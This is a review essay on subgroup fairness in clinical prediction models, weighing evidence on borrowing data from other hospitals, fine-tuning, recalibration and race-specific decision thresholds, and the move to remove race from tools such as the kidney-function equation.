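Hospitals often have too few patients to fine-tune a model for every group. In eICU, a database of intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals, one hospital has 2,529 stays but only 42 by Black patients. It could add records from a hospital with more Black patients, but those patients may differ in how ill they are, how staff record their care and how often they die. Sceptics argue that the harm from mismatched data can offset the benefit of a larger sample, so the effect on any one group is hard to predict.

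### Borrowing patients from another hospital

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this on the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each. For each target hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then trained a new model on those 1,000 patients plus 1,000 from one other hospital. As a control, they trained a model on 2,000 patients from the target hospital. They repeated this with three types of model: logistic regression, a collection of decision trees, and an LSTM (a neural network designed for measurements that arrive over time).

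Adding training data could raise a model's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups of patients. At Hospital 458, adding data from any other hospital made logistic regression more accurate overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always less accurate for patients recorded as Other. At Hospital 420, accuracy rose overall and for White patients, who account for 86 percent of stays there, but sometimes fell considerably for Black patients and those recorded as Other, even when the extra patients came from Hospital 420 itself. At Hospital 167, every addition raised the overall AUROC but lowered it for Black patients.

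These reversals may be less systematic than they look. Black patients account for 5 percent of stays at Hospital 420, so a test set of 400 includes about 18 of them, and one changed prediction moves their accuracy by more than five points. Tan and colleagues averaged over five splits of the data, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. They also compared every later model at a hospital with the same original model. If the original model for Hospital 458 happened to do unusually well on the 20 or so test patients listed as Other, every later model would appear worse for that group.

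The researchers repeated the experiment on records from a Boston hospital, treating elective, urgent and emergency admissions as three sources and predicting death in hospital. The effects again differed between groups, but this adds little evidence because the urgent admissions include only 17 Black and 16 Hispanic patients, and two of the paper's tables list the same changes in accuracy under different racial groups.

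### Choosing which hospital to borrow from

Unpredictable effects would matter less if developers could tell in advance which data would help. Tan and colleagues tried three plausible rules for choosing a hospital: the one where a given patient group makes up the largest share of patients, the one with the most patients from that group, or the one whose patients from that group most resemble the target hospital's. To measure resemblance for Black patients, for example, they trained a classifier to tell the two hospitals' Black patients apart. The closer its performance was to chance, the more similar the patients were.

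With logistic regression, none of these rules had a statistically significant relationship with the change in a group's accuracy, and the results with decision trees were much the same. To test the rule about numbers, the researchers added only one group's patients from the other hospital. Adding more patients still did not reliably produce a larger gain.

The LSTM was an exception, because all three rules were informative for Black patients, though not for other groups. Tan and colleagues discount this because it did not recur with the other models. That is reasonable if the goal is a dependable rule, but it doesn't show that a group's representation never matters. Black patients are the largest minority in these data, so a real relationship would be easiest to detect for them. However, some of the LSTM's large gains for Black patients were at Hospitals 199 and 338, where a test set of 400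 would include only six or seven Black patients.

Small samples also weaken the findings of *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024), an earlier paper that two of the same researchers co-wrote. Shen, Raji and Chen added data from the three hospitals that their selection rule ranked best. At Hospital 443, the accuracy gap between groups fell from 33 to 5 percentage points. At Hospital 199, it rose from 20 to 45 points, and accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 75 to 50 percent. In a group of four patients, one more wrong prediction would produce that fall. The researchers suspect that small samples explain the result.

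### Predicted and actual outcome rates

Tan and colleagues found a better guide in what they call mean discrepancy. This is the mismatch between the share of a group's patients whom the model flags and the share who have the outcome:

mean discrepancy = | share flagged − share with the outcome |

Suppose 10 of 100 Black patients die and the model flags 25. The discrepancy is 15 percentage points. At least 15 of the flagged patients must have survived, so accuracy cannot exceed 85 percent. In general, false alarms and missed cases cancel out in the discrepancy but add up in the error rate, which means that

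accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

Adding a hospital's data can reduce or increase the mismatch between the training data and the target group. If 10 percent of the target group die but 30 percent of the added patients do, a model trained on the combined data may predict too many deaths in the target group. In the eICU experiments, accuracy for a group tended to rise when its mismatch with the training data fell, and this correlation was strong in every minority group.

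The correlation between mean discrepancy and accuracy is partly built into the definition, since a large discrepancy guarantees low accuracy. But a model can have a small discrepancy and still be inaccurate. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model flags 10 survivors instead, its discrepancy is zero because it predicted the right number of deaths, yet it is wrong about 20 patients. Mean discrepancy is also an awkward rule for choosing data, because the developer has to train a model with each candidate hospital's data and compare its output with known outcomes in the target group. A developer who can do that can measure accuracy directly.

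Recalibration addresses the mismatch after training. Tan and colleagues held back 200 patients from the same mixture as the training data and used them to adjust the model's scores to match observed frequencies. If only 10 percent of patients with a predicted risk near 30 percent had the outcome, their corrected prediction would be 10 percent. The case for combining the two methods is that extra patients can help a model learn who is at risk, while recalibration can correct for their different outcome rate.

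The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding 1,000 patients from the hospital that turned out best, middling or worst for each group.

| Added hospital | Black | Black, recalibrated | Other | Other, recalibrated | White | White, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
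| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the combination generally works best. Their figures support this for White patients, who gained from even the worst addition after recalibration. For Black patients, recalibration worsened both the best and worst results. For patients listed as Other, it increased the worst-case loss from 3.4 points to 13. A likely reason is that the 200 patients were usually mostly White, so recalibration mainly fitted White patients' outcome rates.

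They also argue that choosing the right data matters more than recalibrating. But they compare the best hospital without recalibration to the worst hospital with it, which heavily favours that conclusion. They also had to test every hospital to find the best one, so its gains are probably overestimated, much like those from Gao and Cui's choice of the best of three methods. A developer with no way to choose should expect a gain closer to the median, about one point for Black patients.

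### When extra data teach the wrong lesson

Different outcome rates can do more damage if the model can tell where a patient's data came from. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on one of four public chest X-ray collections, then on that collection plus a second. They tested every network on both collections and measured its accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease in each, which gave four accuracies per network. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43 percent), the lowest of the four fell after they added the second collection, even though the test included X-rays from the same hospital as the added data.

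Their explanation is that disease rates differ between hospitals. Radiology reports recorded pneumonia in 6.8 percent of X-rays from one hospital and 1.3 percent from another. A network can often recognise the hospital from a patch of only 8 by 8 pixels, so it can reduce its average error by predicting pneumonia more readily for the first hospital. This shortcut improves accuracy for sick patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, but it misses more of the sick patients at the second. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, the groups where accuracy rose and fell matched those expected from such a shortcut.

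Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients' X-rays until the disease was equally common in both collections. Models trained on the balanced data did better than those trained on the unbalanced data in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of those 45 beat the model trained on a single hospital's data.

These groups are hospitals and disease states, not ethnic groups, but a similar shortcut could form around ethnicity because networks can also recognise patients' race from X-rays. If a developer added a hospital where most patients were Black and few had recorded pneumonia, the model might learn to underestimate pneumonia in Black patients everywhere.

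Balancing the number of patients from each group does not help if the records miss cases in one group. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* (Ma, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) used records from a US birth centre. The model's AUROC was 0.713 for Hispanic women and 0.726 for White women, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training on fewer White women did not improve predictions for Hispanic women. A similar model trained on a national survey had a clearer gap (0.699 and 0.735). Ma and colleagues suspect underreporting and missing records. Only 57 percent of Hispanic women had a depression screening score, compared with 68 percent of all women. Depression was identified in 13 percent of Hispanic women and 22 percent of women overall.

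### One X-ray model, three add-ons

Gaps can also change unpredictably when the training data stay the same. Gupta and colleagues adapted the chest X-ray model Rad-DINO in three ways, using the same 332,249 training images each time. The simplest method added a single layer on top of the frozen model's final output. Another added a small network with a hidden layer. The most complex, attention pooling, combined information from four of Rad-DINO's layers and had 37.8 million adjustable weights.

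Overall AUROC rose as the add-on became more complex for all eight findings, which included diseases, medical devices and "no finding". For pneumonia, it rose from 0.791 to 0.812 to 0.855. The gaps between Asian, Black and White patients did not change consistently with complexity. Compared with the simplest add-on, attention pooling reduced the racial gap for lung lesions but consistently widened it for pneumonia. The choice of add-on made little difference to the gaps for fluid around the lungs and collapsed lungs.

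Gupta and colleagues resampled the test images so that the groups were the same size and had the same disease rates, so differences in disease rates are unlikely to explain the gaps. They also checked how easily a classifier could recover a patient's race from the adapted models. Race was hardest to recover when attention pooling used only Rad-DINO's early layers, yet that version had some of the largest racial gaps, so a developer can't infer the gap from how much a model encodes about race. The study covers one dataset and one measure, AUROC. It did not vary the patients, so it doesn't test whether more diverse data would have helped.

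Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size while raising one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. A larger share helped some groups a lot and others not at all. A model that detects fluid around the lungs was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up none or all of the fine-tuning data. Groups that were rare in the original training data, or for which the original model performed poorly, did not reliably benefit from a larger share.

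Alloula and colleagues propose that the mix matters when the original model represents the groups differently. They compare the lists of numbers that the model produces for patients with the same diagnosis in each group. A distance, ε, measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all. If developers retrain only the last layer, then changing the mix of groups can change a group's accuracy by at most

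2ε + the change in overall accuracy

With an ε of 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, a group's accuracy could rise or fall by at most four percentage points. If the frozen layers produce the same numbers for two patients, the last layer has to make the same prediction for both, so it learns the same rule from either group.

In two chest X-ray foundation models, balancing the fine-tuning data by race or sex had little effect on accuracy. Balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the imaging procedure raised the average accuracy across groups by two to three points. Developers can measure the distances between groups in a model's internal representations before paying for new data, which makes the effects more predictable than Tan and colleagues' results suggest. However, Alloula and colleagues caution that a model insensitive to the balance of White and non-White patients may still be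 sensitive to the balance of more specific ethnic groups.

### When the new dataset is unbalanced

Like pooled training, fine-tuning usually minimises the average error over all patients in its dataset, so an unbalanced dataset can widen a gap between groups. The eye data in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* are 90.3 percent non-Hispanic and 4.3 percent Hispanic, so a change to the weights can lower the average error even if it harms each Hispanic patient 20 times as much as it helps each non-Hispanic patient. Most changes probably help or harm both groups together, so the imbalance matters mainly when a change helps one group and harms the other. The paper's remedy is to minimise the average error plus a penalty for the gap in accuracy.

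The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* is more favourable to fine-tuning. It argues that fine-tuning reduces bias, particularly when the new training data are balanced and carefully chosen, because it makes a model sensitive to those data. That sensitivity also means that fine-tuning on unbalanced or poorly chosen data could increase bias.

An extreme example comes from face recognition, not medicine. In *Subgroup Invariant Perturbation for Unbiased Pre-Trained Model Prediction*, Majumdar, Chhabra and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned networks that sort faces into two racial categories, which the researchers describe as light and dark skin. They trained each network on one collection of photographs, fine-tuned it on another and tested it on new images from that second collection. The table shows the error rates.

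| Original data | Fine-tuning data | Dark-skinned share of fine-tuning collection | Light skin, before and after | Dark skin, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH | UTKFace | 31% | 33.95% → 4.85% | 18.61% → 46.37% |
| LFWA | UTKFace | 31% | 0.08% → 3.55% | 97.45% → 53.44% |
| MORPH | LFWA | 5% | 81.95% → 1.47% | 2.11% → 78.25% |
| UTKFace | LFWA | 5% | 19.85% → 0.71% | 63.86% → 81.76% |
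| UTKFace | MORPH | 80% | 0.31% → 6.04% | 86.45% → 1.85% |
| LFWA | MORPH | 80% | 0.00% → 7.09% | 98.11% → 1.73% |

In the first row, fine-tuning cut the error for light-skinned people from 33.95 to 4.85 percent and raised it for dark-skinned people from 18.61 to 46.37 percent. The gap reversed and grew from 15 to 42 percentage points, while the average of the two error rates barely changed (26.3 to 25.6 percent).

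After fine-tuning, error rates depended far more on the dataset used for fine-tuning than on the one used for the original training, so a model that had worked well for dark-skinned people lost that advantage. Yet fine-tuning on MORPH, which is also unbalanced, nearly closed two very large gaps. MORPH has over 10,000 images of light-skinned people, which may have been enough despite their small share of the dataset. The datasets could also differ in how easy their photographs are to classify.

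This example exaggerates the danger for medicine, because the network's task was to predict race. It could reduce its average error on UTKFace by predicting "light" more often, which raises the error for everyone else. A medical model predicts a disease that occurs in every group, so predicting one outcome more often does not automatically favour one group.

Evidence from clinical text is similar but less dramatic. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* tests how well language models find stigmatising language in patients' notes. It compares fine-tuned models with models that received at most 16 examples in their instructions and kept their weights unchanged. Sensitivity differed between racial groups by an average of 4.6 percentage points in the fine-tuned models and by no more than 1.6 points in the others. The paper cites earlier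 research to suggest unbalanced training data as the cause.

Racially balancing the pretraining data does not reliably narrow gaps between groups either. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), it significantly changed the racial gap in false positive rates in 15 of 78 comparisons, widening it in 7 and narrowing it in 8.

### How defenders of fine-tuning reply

Supporters of fine-tuning can answer that Tan and colleagues did not test it. Tan and colleagues trained on pooled data from two hospitals, whereas fine-tuning on the target group finishes training with data from the patients the model will serve. Daneshjou and colleagues' skin cancer models improved greatly on dark skin after this kind of training, although the fine-tuning data also included light-skinned patients. Thomsen and colleagues tailored training most closely, fine-tuning glucose models on each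 patient's own readings, but the differences involved were tiny.

This is a good reason not to treat the eICU results as evidence that fine-tuning fails. It helps less where local patients are scarce. A hospital with 42 Black patients in its records would probably have to fine-tune on Black patients from elsewhere, and those patients could bring the same differences in illness, treatment and outcome rates. When Tan and colleagues added only the relevant group's patients from other hospitals, the gains were unreliable. They did so in pooled training, however, so whether fine-tuning would have used those patients better is an open question. (Moving a finished model to another hospital is a separate problem, because the model then learns nothing from the new patients.)

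Other studies show that borrowed or more diverse data can help. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, a model performed badly for patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Adding such patients from other hospitals to the training data raised its AUROC for them, and with 2,000 of them, it performed about as well as for many other groups. Most of the groups Tan and colleagues could add had fewer than 1,000 patients, which may be one reason their results were weaker. But the patients with anaemia and lung disease share a clinical condition, which may make them more alike than people who share an ethnic category.

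*GestaltMatcher Database* describes a system that matches photographs of patients' faces to rare genetic diseases. The researchers added either more European patients or non-European patients to its training data. Averaged across ancestry groups, the system's first suggestion was correct in 50 percent of cases with the European data and 67 percent with the diverse data. Accuracy rose for almost every non-European group and fell by about 4 percent for Europeans. The sceptics are right that such gains are not automatic, but in this case the benefit was large and the loss for Europeans was modest.

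Another reply is that Gupta and colleagues kept Rad-DINO frozen. An add-on can only use information that the frozen layers already extract from an X-ray, whereas full fine-tuning can change those layers. Alloula and colleagues' results support this distinction. The effect of a group's share of the training data on the model's error was up to ten times as large when they let every layer change as when they retrained only the last layer.

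The small effects of balancing data by race in frozen models may understate how much full fine-tuning can help a group. But because full fine-tuning is more sensitive to the training data, using it on a dataset with few Black patients could also worsen predictions for those patients more than adding a layer to a frozen model would.

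## The case for adjusting decision thresholds instead of retraining

Retraining changes the scores a model gives to patients, but a hospital can also leave the scores alone and change the decision threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer who finds a gap between racial groups should examine the threshold first. A model that ranks patients equally well in every group may still make different errors in each, because all groups share one threshold.

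### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed among healthy patients and among sick patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. In group one, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 2. In group two, both averages are 0.5 higher. Both groups have a threshold of 1, except in the last column, which shows the results if the hospital raises group two's threshold to 1.5.

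| | Group one, threshold 1 | Group two, threshold 1 | Group two, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average score, sick | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 93% | 84% |

AUROC depends only on how far apart the sick and the healthy are within a group. If a random sick patient and a random healthy patient come from the same group, the difference between their scores averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √2, so

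AUROC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.92

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Adding half a point to everyone's score changes nothing here. It does change who crosses the threshold. A healthy patient in group one has to score a full standard deviation above average to cause a false alarm, and a healthy patient in group two only half of one.

Neither group is clearly worse off. If each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are sick, the model misses 16 sick patients in group one and 7 in group two, but raises 143 false alarms in group one and 278 in group two. Raising group two's threshold to 1.5 makes both error rates equal across the groups without retraining, but the model then misses nine more sick patients in group two.

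Whether the hospital should do this depends on why the scores differ. If 10 percent of patients in both groups have the disease, a score of 1 means a 10 percent risk in group one and a 4 percent risk in group two. The model overstates risk in group two, and a threshold of 1.5 corrects for that because a score of 1.5 there means a 10 percent risk. If instead 23 percent of group two have the disease, a score of 1 means a 10 percent risk in both groups, so the higher scores in group two are right. Raising the threshold would still equalise the error rates, but the model would then flag patients in group one above a 10 percent risk and patients in group two only above a 23 percent risk.

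The figures in the table are the same in both situations. To tell them apart, a hospital has to check calibration in each group. (When disease rates differ, a realistic model generally can't have both equal error rates and scores that mean the same risk in every group.)

### The dispute over missed disease

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) began the chest X-ray debate with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on three public collections, separately and then combined, for a total of 707,626 images. They focused on the label "no finding", which applies when a patient's radiology report mentions none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is a sick patient classified as healthy, so they call its rate the underdiagnosis rate. They consider this error potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis,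 because a misdiagnosed patient still sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake, while software that sorts patients by urgency would give low priority to a patient classified as healthy.

Only one of the three collections, from a Boston hospital, included patients' race and insurance. In that collection, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and those with Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women.

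The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpret this as selective underdiagnosis, since a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. But a shared threshold produces the same pattern when one group's scores are shifted, as in the example above. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same pattern in a foundation model trained on both images and text, so it is not limited to older networks.

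Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that a single threshold should be expected to give unequal errors in these data because the groups differ in age and disease prevalence. In the Stanford data, 7 percent of White women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21 percent of Black women under 40. Developers can correct for such differences by resampling the data, reweighting the training or adjusting thresholds. But if the labels are wrong because doctors underdiagnose a group, Bernhardt and colleagues think the best remedy, and perhaps the only one, is to label the images again.

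They also objected that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random, so any label bias was in the test data too and could hide a model's errors. Such bias can also make a good model look bad. If doctors wrote "no finding" for 20 of 100 sick patients in one group, a model that recognises all 100 as sick appears to raise 20 false alarms. This can't directly explain the original result, which was underdiagnosis, because it makes a group look overdiagnosed. But a gap measured against such labels, or the lack of one, is weak evidence about the model. The labels were also noisy. Software had extracted them from written reports, and its F1 score for "no finding" (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are correct) was only 0.76 when checked against radiologists.

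Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for*, made the related point that other differences between patients can be mistaken for a difference between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases, and argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where disease rates differ, because missing more of a group's disease disadvantages its members whatever the cause.

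### Matching the patients

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained the same type of network on the Boston and Stanford collections and set one threshold for each finding to give an overall false positive rate of 20 percent. They then drew new test sets in which the racial groups were equal in size, similar in age and equally likely to have the disease. The table shows the Boston results. A pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

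| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, but called healthy: original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Sick, but called healthy: matched test set | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion: original | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion: matched | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| False positive rate for pleural effusion: original | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| False positive rate for pleural effusion: matched | 22% | 22% | 16% |

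Matching reduced the gap in missed disease between Black and White patients from six percentage points to one. At Stanford, a gap of three points disappeared. Matching disease rates alone could not have produced these changes, because each percentage in the table is calculated only among sick patients or only among healthy ones. Most of the change must come from age. Black patients in Boston were a few years younger on average, and the network's internal representation placed younger patients closer to "no finding".

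That explains the gap, but the hospital's actual Black patients are still younger than its White patients, and at the shared threshold the model still misses disease more often in the Black patients. Glocker and colleagues think most of the shifts mean that the models perform differently across groups, not worse, but they acknowledge that a consistently higher rate for "no finding" would leave some patients more likely to go undiagnosed.

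For pleural effusion, matching hardly helped. The Boston model ranked Black patients' X-rays slightly better than White patients' (AUROC 0.90 and 0.89 in the matched set) but flagged them less often, whether or not fluid was present. A lower threshold for Black patients would address that. At Stanford, the ranking was also slightly worse for Black patients (AUROC 0.85 compared with 0.87), and changing the threshold does not improve the ranking.

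Another of their experiments bears on whether more diverse training data would help. They tested the Stanford model on Boston patients. Black patients supplied 7 percent of its training images, compared with 18 percent for the Boston model. On these patients, both models called 25 percent of sick Black patients and 19 percent of sick White patients healthy. The gap varied with the patients tested, and having more than twice the share of training images from Black patients made no visible difference. This is only one pair of hospitals, and they differ in many other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that under-representation caused this particular gap.

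The models might also have used race itself as a shortcut, since networks can recognise it from X-rays. Glocker and colleagues froze a disease model and trained a new last layer to predict race, which reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. The same method reached 0.77 to 0.79 with a network that had previously seen only everyday photographs, so recovering race from a model doesn't establish that the model relies on it. They found no strong evidence that their disease models relied on race, though they couldn't exclude weaker effects.

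### The same comparison in 117 models

Glocker and colleagues examined a few networks and two labels. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the pattern is general. They froze nine public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and trained a separate last layer on each encoder for each of 13 chest X-ray findings, which gave 117 models. Each model had one threshold for all patients, chosen to catch 80 percent of positive cases in a validation set. The researchers then compared racial groups separately within the Boston and Stanford hospitals.

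Each difference in the table is between the highest and lowest group. Noise in the estimates makes this difference greater than zero even when the groups are truly equal, so the table also gives the difference expected by chance.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUROC (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
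| Models with a significant racial difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate (expected by chance) | 11.8 points (3.8) | 5.9 points (2.9) |

At the Boston hospital, the typical model raised 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in one racial group than in another. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. In 60 of the Boston models, the same group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity, compared with about 29 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Among patients under 40, the models typically raised false alarms on 13 percent of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 percent of those from White patients, but they caught 50 percent of findings in Hispanic patients and 70 percent in White patients.

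Combining the hospitals would have been misleading. On the pooled test patients, 40 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC, and the median difference in false positive rate was 21 points. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so part of the apparent racial difference was a difference between hospitals.

Lotfinia and colleagues also pretrained their own encoders, some on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category. Balancing did not reliably help, which matches the 78 individual comparisons. The median within-hospital difference in false positive rate was 9.6 points with balanced pretraining, 8.9 with the ordinary mix, and 9.3 with an encoder that had random weights. The racial mix of the pretraining data therefore isn't what produces these gaps. However, the researchers balanced only the pretraining data. They trained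 the final layer of each model on the usual unbalanced mix of patients, so the experiment provides little evidence about fine-tuning on balanced data.

### How far the result reaches

The absence of significant AUROC gaps is weaker evidence of equal performance than it may seem. Even before the correction for testing many models, the difference had to exceed about 0.08 in a typical Boston model, and about 0.07 at Stanford, to count as significant. To see what the test could detect, the researchers assigned race labels at random and added noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test detected the resulting gap in a quarter of cases when the typical AUROC difference was 0.04, and in 64 percent when it was 0.08. Pooled training left a gap of 0.06 in Gao and Cui's cancer tasks, and this test could easily miss a gap of that size.

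False positive rates are easier to measure than sensitivity, because most X-rays lack any given finding and positive cases are scarcer. This may partly explain why 107 models showed a significant racial difference in false positive rates while none showed one in sensitivity at either hospital, although a pure shift in scores would change sensitivity too. The main evidence for a trade-off is the ordering of the groups. At Stanford, the same group was lowest on both measures in 48 of the 117 models, only slightly more than the 39 expected by chance. These models are also not independent, since they share test patients and many share an encoder.

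Lotfinia and colleagues froze all the encoders and recommend repeating the comparison on fine-tuned models. They didn't test new thresholds either, so they identified a gap but didn't show that it can be closed safely.

Their wider evidence mostly supports the threshold explanation. In nine published studies from six kinds of imaging, at most 1 of 34 AUROC differences between patient groups was significant, compared with 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate. But within hospitals, AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models. Their own skin and retinal models showed no significant difference by skin type, race or ethnicity in any measure, so those models provide no evidence for the threshold explanation.

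### What a new threshold can fix

A threshold is a single number, so a hospital can estimate it from far fewer patients than it would need to adjust thousands of weights. It can also do this with a commercial model whose weights it can't see. Fine-tuning may sometimes achieve little more than resetting the threshold would, as with the fall in false alarms in Al Noman and colleagues' intensive care study. Researchers should therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the original model, after resetting the original's threshold for each group, before they credit fine-tuning with more equal error rates.

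But moving a threshold would not change the AUROC gaps between ancestry groups in the genetic studies. Nor would it fix the skin cancer model DeepDerm, which ranked lesions on dark skin no better than chance before fine-tuning. If a hospital lowered the threshold for dark skin until the model caught 69 percent of cancers there, as it did on light skin, the model would also flag roughly 69 percent of the benign lesions. Sensitivity would be equal, but the model would still be useless for patients with dark skin. Fine-tuning, by contrast, improved the ranking.

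Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raised practical objections to separate thresholds in their original paper. Thresholds based on small groups are unreliable. If a hospital picks a cut-off for 80 percent sensitivity from 20 sick patients, the true sensitivity will typically be off by about nine percentage points. Overlapping categories make this worse, since combining four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance would require 96 thresholds. A hospital can easily equalise one error rate, but this may open a gap in the other. It can equalise both if the groups' curves of sensitivity against false positive rate cross at a useful point. Otherwise, it must make some decisions for the better-served group partly at random, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues question whether making a model worse for one group is ethical.

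They also point out that people describe their own race inconsistently, depending on age, social position and how long they have lived in a society. A threshold that depends on race inherits those inconsistencies, along with the errors in hospital records.

Some thresholds don't depend on the patient's race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views, such as images taken from the front or the back. A hospital could likewise set its own threshold, or one for each age band. These thresholds would probably leave part of the gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients from the same hospital, with the same view and in the same age band, the racial difference in false positive rate was still significant in 88 of the 117 models.

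### Race in clinical decisions

To close the rest of the gap, a hospital would have to treat two patients with the same score differently because of their race. American medicine has spent the past several years trying to stop this. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

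The best-known case is eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from the level of creatinine, a by-product of muscle breakdown. A 1999 equation raised the estimate for Black patients, based partly on studies with few Black participants. WHYY, a Philadelphia public broadcaster, reports that this could overstate their kidney function by as much as 16 percent. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece, traces the adjustment to racist assumptions about Black people's muscle mass.

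This adjustment had the same effect as a group-specific threshold. US patients can begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. If the equation adds 16 percent for Black patients, their unadjusted result has to fall to about 17 first. Black patients therefore waited longer than other patients with the same kidney function, even though they were the group that needed help.

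When researchers in Boston removed the race adjustment from the kidney-function equation and recalculated the results of 2,225 Black patients with chronic kidney disease, 743 (33 percent) moved to a more severe stage, according to Brigham and Women's, the hospital where some of the researchers worked. Of these, 64 met the criteria for a transplant referral. The body that runs the national transplant list then required hospitals to search old records for Black candidates whom the equation had delayed. *Medical societies play big role in righting kidney-care inequity*, an American Medical Association article by Robeznieks, reports that the change cut the wait by a median of 1.7 years for thousands of patients. In Philadelphia-area health systems, 721 patients joined the list or moved up it, according to *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* by AONL, an association of nurse leaders.

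These are large effects on access, but not yet on health. Because donor kidneys are scarce, moving one patient up the list moves another down, and the argument for doing so is that the earlier order was wrong.

Other tools have followed more slowly. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended lung function equations that don't use race, according to the American Geriatrics Society's *E-LeNS Email Archive*. An earlier overview, KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, notes that removing the lung correction reveals more disease, and more severe disease, among Black patients. CERCA, a New York City coalition, reported after two years that seven health systems had dropped race from one of its three priority tools. McGovern (2026) writes in *From Equation to Equity* that even the new kidney equation has spread unevenly. According to AONL's *Race-based algorithms to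 guide care are difficult to change*, University of Pittsburgh researchers identified at least 40 clinical algorithms that still adjust for race, and nobody can compel hospitals to abandon them.

### When leaving race out makes predictions worse

The kidney adjustment made Black patients look healthier, but other tools can make them look sicker. In *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*, Lin (2021) repeats a colleague's complaint that the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart attack and stroke give a 40-year-old Black man who doesn't smoke a higher risk than a White man of the same age who does. That is hard to defend as biology. But if Black men's average risk really is higher, for whatever social reason, an equation that ignores race and doesn't measure those reasons will tend to understate it, and some men who would benefit from preventive drugs won't be offered them. The American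 Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations omit race. The Undark article calls them highly accurate, though accuracy across a whole population doesn't guarantee good calibration in each group.

*Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* summarises a study that measured this trade-off for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in US adults. The researchers took recommended models that use race, then averaged race out of their predictions. The resulting estimates were substantially miscalibrated across racial and ethnic groups, but keeping race had a smaller clinical benefit than expected, largely because at least 95 percent of people would get the same decision either way. The rest mostly have risks close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening nearly cancel out.

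On this evidence, ignoring race does distort risk estimates, but the distortion usually matters less to patients than one would expect from the calibration figures. However, the study used the race-aware models as its benchmark, so it can't detect where those models are wrong about a group. It also assumed that screening costs and the benefit of finding a disease are the same for everyone. The result may not hold for X-ray models. In the worked example above, moving group two's threshold from 1 to 1.5 changes the classification of about 15 percent of its healthy patients.

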